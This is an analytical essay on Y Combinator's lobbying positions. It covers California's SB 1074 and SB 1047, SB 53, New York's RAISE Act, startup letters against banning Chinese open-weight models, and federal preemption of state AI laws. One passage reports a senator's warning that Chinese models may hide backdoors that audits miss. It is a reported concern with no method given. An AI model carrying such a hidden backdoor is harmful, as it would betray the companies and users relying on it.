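More than 275 organisations and businesses supported SB 1074 and 29 opposed it. The opponents included Google, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group. The chamber and TechNet argued that the bill would force platforms to negotiate prices and access with their rivals, which could look like collusion. They also expected rivals to file weak claims in the hope of a settlement. Apple told lawmakers that the similar European law had stifled innovation and created privacy risks.

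Critics had a strong objection to the bill's breadth. The bill defined self-preferencing to include "default status" and "integration depth", so a phone maker that set its own camera app as the default might have broken the rule. The company would then have had to prove in court that the arrangement was justified. An exception for information with only one correct answer, such as the time or a unit conversion, was too narrow to help much.

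The California Law Revision Commission, which had studied the state's antitrust laws since 2022, had already recommended against singling out one industry. Unlike federal law, California's main antitrust statute generally does not cover a single company acting alone. Assembly Bill 1776 contained the commission's proposal to fill that gap for every sector. Gibson Dunn's *Latest California Antitrust Proposal Fails While Others Remain Under Consideration* (2026) presents SB 1074 as a departure from that work. Julian Kleinbrodt, a partner at the law firm, testified at the April hearing. The commission's approach avoids an arbitrary size limit, but it would leave startups waiting for courts to decide which kinds of self-preferencing are illegal.

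Google also argued that investors were investing heavily in AI companies that competed with its services. YC had told a federal court almost the opposite in a May 2025 brief, which Tan quotes in *The New Octopus*. The brief described a "kill zone" around Google in which investors hesitated to fund possible competitors. Both claims could be true of different markets, since YC was writing about search and text advertising. However, nobody can count the companies that investors declined to fund, and YC has a stake in the dispute.

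### Whether a $100 million threshold protects large firms

The argument about compliance costs is strongest against rules that apply to every company. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on a company whose models cost less than $100 million to train, so it could not have burdened a small startup with paperwork.

The bill could have favoured the biggest of the companies it covered. If compliance had cost $2 million per model, it would have added 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion one. A well-funded newcomer would have been at a slight disadvantage to Google, while companies below the threshold would have had a slight advantage over both. These effects are small compared with the cost of training the models. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had expected it to protect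 them.

A better argument that SB 1047 would have helped some large firms depends on Lofgren's objection about open-weight models. If Meta had stopped publishing its models because of the risk of liability, startups would have had to buy more from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The bill could have raised those companies' costs and still brought them more customers.

YC's support for SB 1074 also weakens the argument that thresholds don't protect startups. Cutler praised that bill for "tightly scoping obligations to only the very largest platforms", and Wiener had defended SB 1047 in much the same way. SB 1074's $1 trillion threshold does exclude startups more reliably than SB 1047's $100 million one, since a startup could raise $100 million to train a model but would no longer be a startup if it were worth $1 trillion.

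### Selling startups to large companies

Venture investors make money when a company they have backed goes public or another company buys it. The buyers are often the large firms that Lowe wants to restrain. David Karpf, a professor of media and public affairs at George Washington University, told Gazetteer SF for *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* that the Little Tech campaign was "not really about competition" but about giving venture capitalists "the exit opportunities they want".

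Karpf took his example from a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda*, which complains that regulators stop large companies from buying startups, so it is evidence about a16z, not YC. Tan's writing supports Karpf's argument better. His article on SB 1074 includes an infographic warning that breaking up the giants "kills the 'exit' incentive", and in *The New Octopus* he treats a forced sale of Google's Android as a last resort.

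Lowe has answered this objection twice. In 2023 he told Axios that even a founder who wants to sell is better off with five interested buyers. A year later he told Bloomberg that YC hoped for "four or five willing acquirers" instead of a single offer made with "a gun to your head".

He is right about the price. Suppose a startup would be worth $50 million on its own, and Google would pay up to $200 million for it and Microsoft up to $180 million. If Google is the only bidder, it can open with an offer just over $50 million. If Microsoft is also bidding, Google has to pay more than $180 million. YC also has a financial reason to oppose self-preferencing, because it makes a startup less valuable to any buyer.

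But more bidders do not necessarily mean more competition after the sale. All five could be trillion-dollar companies, and the winner might be buying a future rival. The Judiciary Committee's analysis attributes much of today's concentration to acquisitions such as Google's purchase of YouTube and Facebook's purchase of Instagram, and cites a count of 214 acquisitions by Google alone. SB 1074 did not restrict such deals. Karpf's criticism therefore barely weakens Lowe's case against self-preferencing, but it is a good reason to be wary of YC's advice on mergers and breakups.

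Others object to the "Little Tech" label. Gary Shapiro, who led the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, said that large and small technology companies "agree on everything" except in extremely narrow areas. Lowe partly agrees, and told Tan that YC and Microsoft agree about immigration for skilled workers. But SB 1074 was not a narrow disagreement. Gazetteer SF asked whether a startup still counts as little if it is backed by YC or a16z, which raised more than $7 billion in 2024. Such a startup may well be small, but its large investors do much of the lobbying in its name.

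### The letters on Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Test results showed it was better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. The administration had considered restrictions the year before, including a trade blacklist that would have required Americans to get a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

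The Little Tech Association responded with letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. Nearly 200 companies backed the appeal, and YC was among the signatories. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes them as wanting "world-leading American open-weight models" and continued access to foreign ones. Lowe has no documented role in the association. Its executive director, Harry Godfrey, spoke for it, and press reports of the letters do not mention Lowe.

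The startups' main argument was about cost. Suhail Doshi, the founder of Particle and a member of the association, predicted in The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die" and send their money to Anthropic. This was probably an exaggeration. A startup with $500,000 in the bank that spends $30,000 a month on staff and rent and $5,000 on a Chinese model can last about fourteen months. If an American replacement costs five times as much, it can last about nine, which would be a serious loss but would not close the company immediately. Companies that use AI much more heavily would suffer more. Larger firms like the cheaper models too. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash, a YC alumnus, planned to use Chinese models for routine analysis and an American provider for sensitive work.

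According to The Next Web, Anthropic and OpenAI pushed hardest for restrictions, citing security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying the opposite was "at least as likely". Senator Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, warned in a letter published by his office that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors that audits could miss. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia servers and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs.

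The association replied that a ban on American companies using the models would not stop their spread elsewhere, as The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reported. This answers Amodei's worry about attackers well, because they could still download the weights abroad. It does not address Cotton's concern, because a ban would keep a model with a backdoor out of American companies. Restricting the models to less sensitive work, as DoorDash planned to do, might reduce that risk with fewer drawbacks. As for the alleged copying, a ban would reduce Moonshot's American business but could not recall weights the company had already published.

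Some of the largest technology companies sided with the startups. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed a separate letter in favour of open-weight models. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, the companies also argued that such models spare startups from "paying frontier-model prices". Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out the computers, so both had commercial reasons to agree.

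A White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation". In August the administration left open models out of its new AI framework, although Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) noted that this did not settle how the administration would treat Chinese ones. The startups had avoided a ban for the time being, but little evidence suggests that their letters were the reason. The official said the administration had never seriously discussed a blanket ban, and Nvidia and Microsoft had far more influence in Washington than the association did.

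## State AI laws after the veto and federal preemption

States continued to regulate AI after Newsom's veto. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, and New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Meanwhile, Congress considered overriding both states. YC took part in these disputes mostly through a coalition.

### The American Innovators Network

The American Innovators Network launched in April 2025 with YC, a16z and three smaller companies (Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph) as its named partners. It lobbies and advertises on behalf of Little Tech. Axios reported that it would work on state and federal policy under an executive director who had advised Paul Ryan, the former House Speaker and a Republican.

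Speaking for YC at the launch, Lowe said that "six or so huge companies" should not be "dictating policies in Washington and statehouses across the country". He was objecting to who had influence, and he did not say which level of government should regulate AI. Lowe has made no documented statement on SB 53, the RAISE Act, the moratorium or federal preemption, so the network's views on them are not evidence of his.

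YC's responsibility is easier to judge, because the American Innovators Network (2026) still listed it as one of 31 partners in April 2026, after the network had spent a year campaigning against state AI laws. Another partner was Speedrun, a16z's own startup programme. YC evidently did not object strongly enough to leave, but how much it paid the network and how much say it had in the network's decisions are unknown.

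### The 2025 moratorium

In spring 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Under a Senate version, states that regulated AI risked losing money from a $42 billion broadband programme.

The network supported the Senate effort led by Ted Cruz of Texas. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, it argued that complying with a patchwork of state rules "on a paper-thin budget has become a complete barrier to entry for startups". It promised to have supporters in all 50 states contact their senators. The barrier was not complete, since YC alone had expected to fund hundreds of AI startups in 2024.

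The network called the measure a "temporary pause". According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the moratorium's supporters gave it this new name and shortened it from ten years to five. They also added an exception for laws that do not single out AI, but the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

O'Donoghue (2025) pointed out in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* that large technology companies had also come to support the moratorium. Startups and large companies can have the same interest in a law, but the agreement was awkward for a coalition that had just launched to counter the largest companies' influence.

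### The campaign against the RAISE Act

In June 2025 the network sent New York legislators a memo opposing RAISE and other AI bills. It argued that the bills would restrict open-source development and consolidate power for "big tech", according to City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. The network also warned that teachers could face legal trouble for using AI and that students could face rules meant for companies like OpenAI. These warnings may have been about the other bills, but they did not fit RAISE, which then covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

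Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year. It had also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other state bills. Almost $60,000 of that paid for Google ads about RAISE, which appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads described the bill as bad for startups and supplied a form letter addressed to Governor Kathy Hochul.

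One contract paid for "grassroots mobilization" and for recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". This was closer to astroturfing, in the sense Lowe had used in 2023, than YC's campaign against SB 1047 was, because YC had started with founders it knew.

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored RAISE, complained that venture capital groups in California had declined to negotiate over the text and then paid to fight it. He did not name YC. Wiener had made a similar complaint about YC in 2024.

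### How the new laws differ from SB 1047

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December with amendments that made it much more like California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The table shows how much both laws differ from SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, final bill | SB 53 | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, as amended |
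|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
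| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million for a first violation |

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but the law does not dictate what the plan contains. A developer that publishes an honest plan and follows it is not liable under SB 53 if a criminal misuses its model. This removes YC's main objection from 2024. The jail claim also has no basis here, because the penalties are civil and the law excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

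SB 53 also resolves the dispute about open-weight models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. It also does not ban the release of risky models, so it gives companies much less reason to keep their weights private, which had been Lofgren's concern. RAISE originally contained such a ban, so the network had a reasonable argument about open-source development until Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

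Venture-backed startups gained most from the revenue test. A startup with $20 million in sales that spent $150 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have faced all of SB 1047's duties. Under SB 53 it must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it does not need a full risk plan. RAISE as first passed would have covered the company fully. In Transformer's view, the bill would also have covered Safe Superintelligence, a startup with no revenue founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever.

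YC's complaint about the computing threshold still applies to SB 53. So does Newsom's objection to SB 1047, which he vetoed partly because it covered only the largest models. He then signed SB 53, which placed its main duties on even fewer developers. This supports the suspicion that model size was not his real reason for the veto.

Supporters of regulation made substantial concessions to get SB 53 passed. Legislators dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. They also barred California's cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models.

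The committee's summary of positions listed several trade groups as opponents but not YC or the network. After Newsom signed the bill, the network said in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that it shared the aim of transparency, but it still objected to regulation "at the model level" and feared 50 different compliance regimes. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, it thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised "the unique needs of Little Tech" but complained that the law added to a patchwork "for small developers to navigate". The law is for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small developers have almost nothing in it to navigate.

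### The patchwork argument

The argument is stronger for laws that cover small companies. Colorado and Utah require different disclosures about AI, and O'Donoghue wrote that companies therefore need a separate compliance process for each. If a ten-person startup sold an AI customer-service assistant in ten states and paid $15,000 a year to comply with each state's rules, it would pay $150,000 a year, roughly an engineer's salary. A company with a thousand times the sales might pay little more.

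Another example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), it has no size threshold, so it applies to startups as well as the largest laboratories. Writing one summary is not a great burden, but a startup may have to comply with many small requirements like this.

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, rejects the argument against a patchwork of state AI laws. He points out that frontier laws such as SB 53 apply to a few very rich companies, for which compliance is a "rounding error". The state laws that cover smaller AI companies mostly require notices and transparency, and businesses in other industries already follow similar state rules. Weinberg had seen no systematic evidence that state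 AI laws slowed innovation, but many of the laws were new, so the lack of evidence does not show that they had no such effect.

O'Donoghue accepted that differing state rules cost startups proportionally more, but knew of no clear case where obeying one state's AI law meant breaking another's. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours will meet the deadlines in both California's and New York's frontier AI laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer, in *The State of State AI Law* (2025), thought that states with similar rules could even lay the groundwork for a common standard. However, Illinois has since added a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

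The moratorium was also flawed because it offered nothing to replace the state laws. Federal preemption normally replaces state rules with federal ones. O'Donoghue noted that even the tobacco industry realised it would have to accept warning labels when it asked Congress to override state rules in 1965. In June 2025 the network supported a pause without a federal framework. Its later statements called for one, which is an easier position to defend.

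Startups face costs from differing state laws, but RAISE was a poor target for a campaign about those costs. Laws like AB 2013 were a bigger threat to the small companies in the network's advertisements.

### Preemption in Congress and the White House

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). LawAI described an effort to add preemption to the annual defence bill. President Trump demanded a single federal standard that month, and in December he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation. The order expressed the administration's policy, but Congress still had to write the standard. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

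In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years and set federal rules for the largest developers. DLA Piper's *US Federal* judged that the draft could displace the three states' frontier laws but would leave many others in place, including those on commercial chatbots. The startup selling a customer-service assistant in ten states would therefore have gained little. It would have escaped AB 2013 if it trained its own model, but would still have had to follow each state's chatbot rules.

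The two representatives followed this in July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national rules on independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. Supporters of preemption had offered no new safety rules in the 2025 moratorium, but a year later a leading bill to override state laws included audits and risk assessments like those in SB 1047. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

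Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, and the state laws remained in place. Democrats were due to control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) said the patchwork of state laws would probably survive the change, but that a federal standard was possible.

### Whether YC's positions are consistent

In March 2026, YC co-sponsored SB 1074, a California bill against self-preferencing by the largest platforms, while it belonged to a coalition that wanted national AI rules. YC's co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 53. The argument against having 50 sets of state AI rules might seem to apply to state platform rules as well.

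SB 1074 would have burdened only about five companies, all of which could afford to comply. This is one defence, but Weinberg makes the same argument for SB 53. If a high threshold makes a state law acceptable, the network should have had little objection to SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act.

YC would do better to distinguish between building a model and using it to harm someone. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a16z argues that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. The network likewise said that New York should enforce laws against harmful uses. Self-preferencing concerns how a platform treats other businesses, whether or not it uses AI, and states have long had antitrust laws alongside the federal ones. On this view, the federal government would set the rules for training models, while California could still punish Google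 for burying a rival's product. YC has not published this defence, but it is coherent, and SB 1074 is compatible with a preemption law as narrow as the June 2026 draft.

The 2025 moratorium is much harder to reconcile with SB 1074. It covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, and O'Donoghue thought it could block a New York law on addictive social media feeds. SB 1074 would have regulated how platforms rank products, and some of its bans applied to chatbots and AI summaries. A court might have exempted the bill under the moratorium's exception for general laws. Otherwise, the moratorium that YC's coalition supported could have stopped California from enforcing parts of the bill that YC sponsored a year later.
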